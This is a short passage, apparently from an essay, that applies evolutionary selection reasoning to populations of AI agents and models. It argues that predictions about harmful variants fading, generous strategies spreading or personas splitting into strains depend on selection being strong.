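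The population thresholds also apply as long as operators start more copies of agents that do well and stop those that don't. Operators can do this deliberately, even if the agents have no inherited differences.

Predictions about how traits will change are more likely to fail if selection is weak. The prediction that something passed only from a model to its successors will become milder depends on harmful variants leaving fewer successors. The prediction that generous strategies will spread depends on players copying whatever scores well. Douglas's prediction that personas will split into distinct strains requires selection strong enough to act within a year. If selection is weak, a harmful text could stay harmful for as long as its hosts keep it, and a cooperative agent could disappear for an unrelated reason, such as its operator cancelling a subscription.
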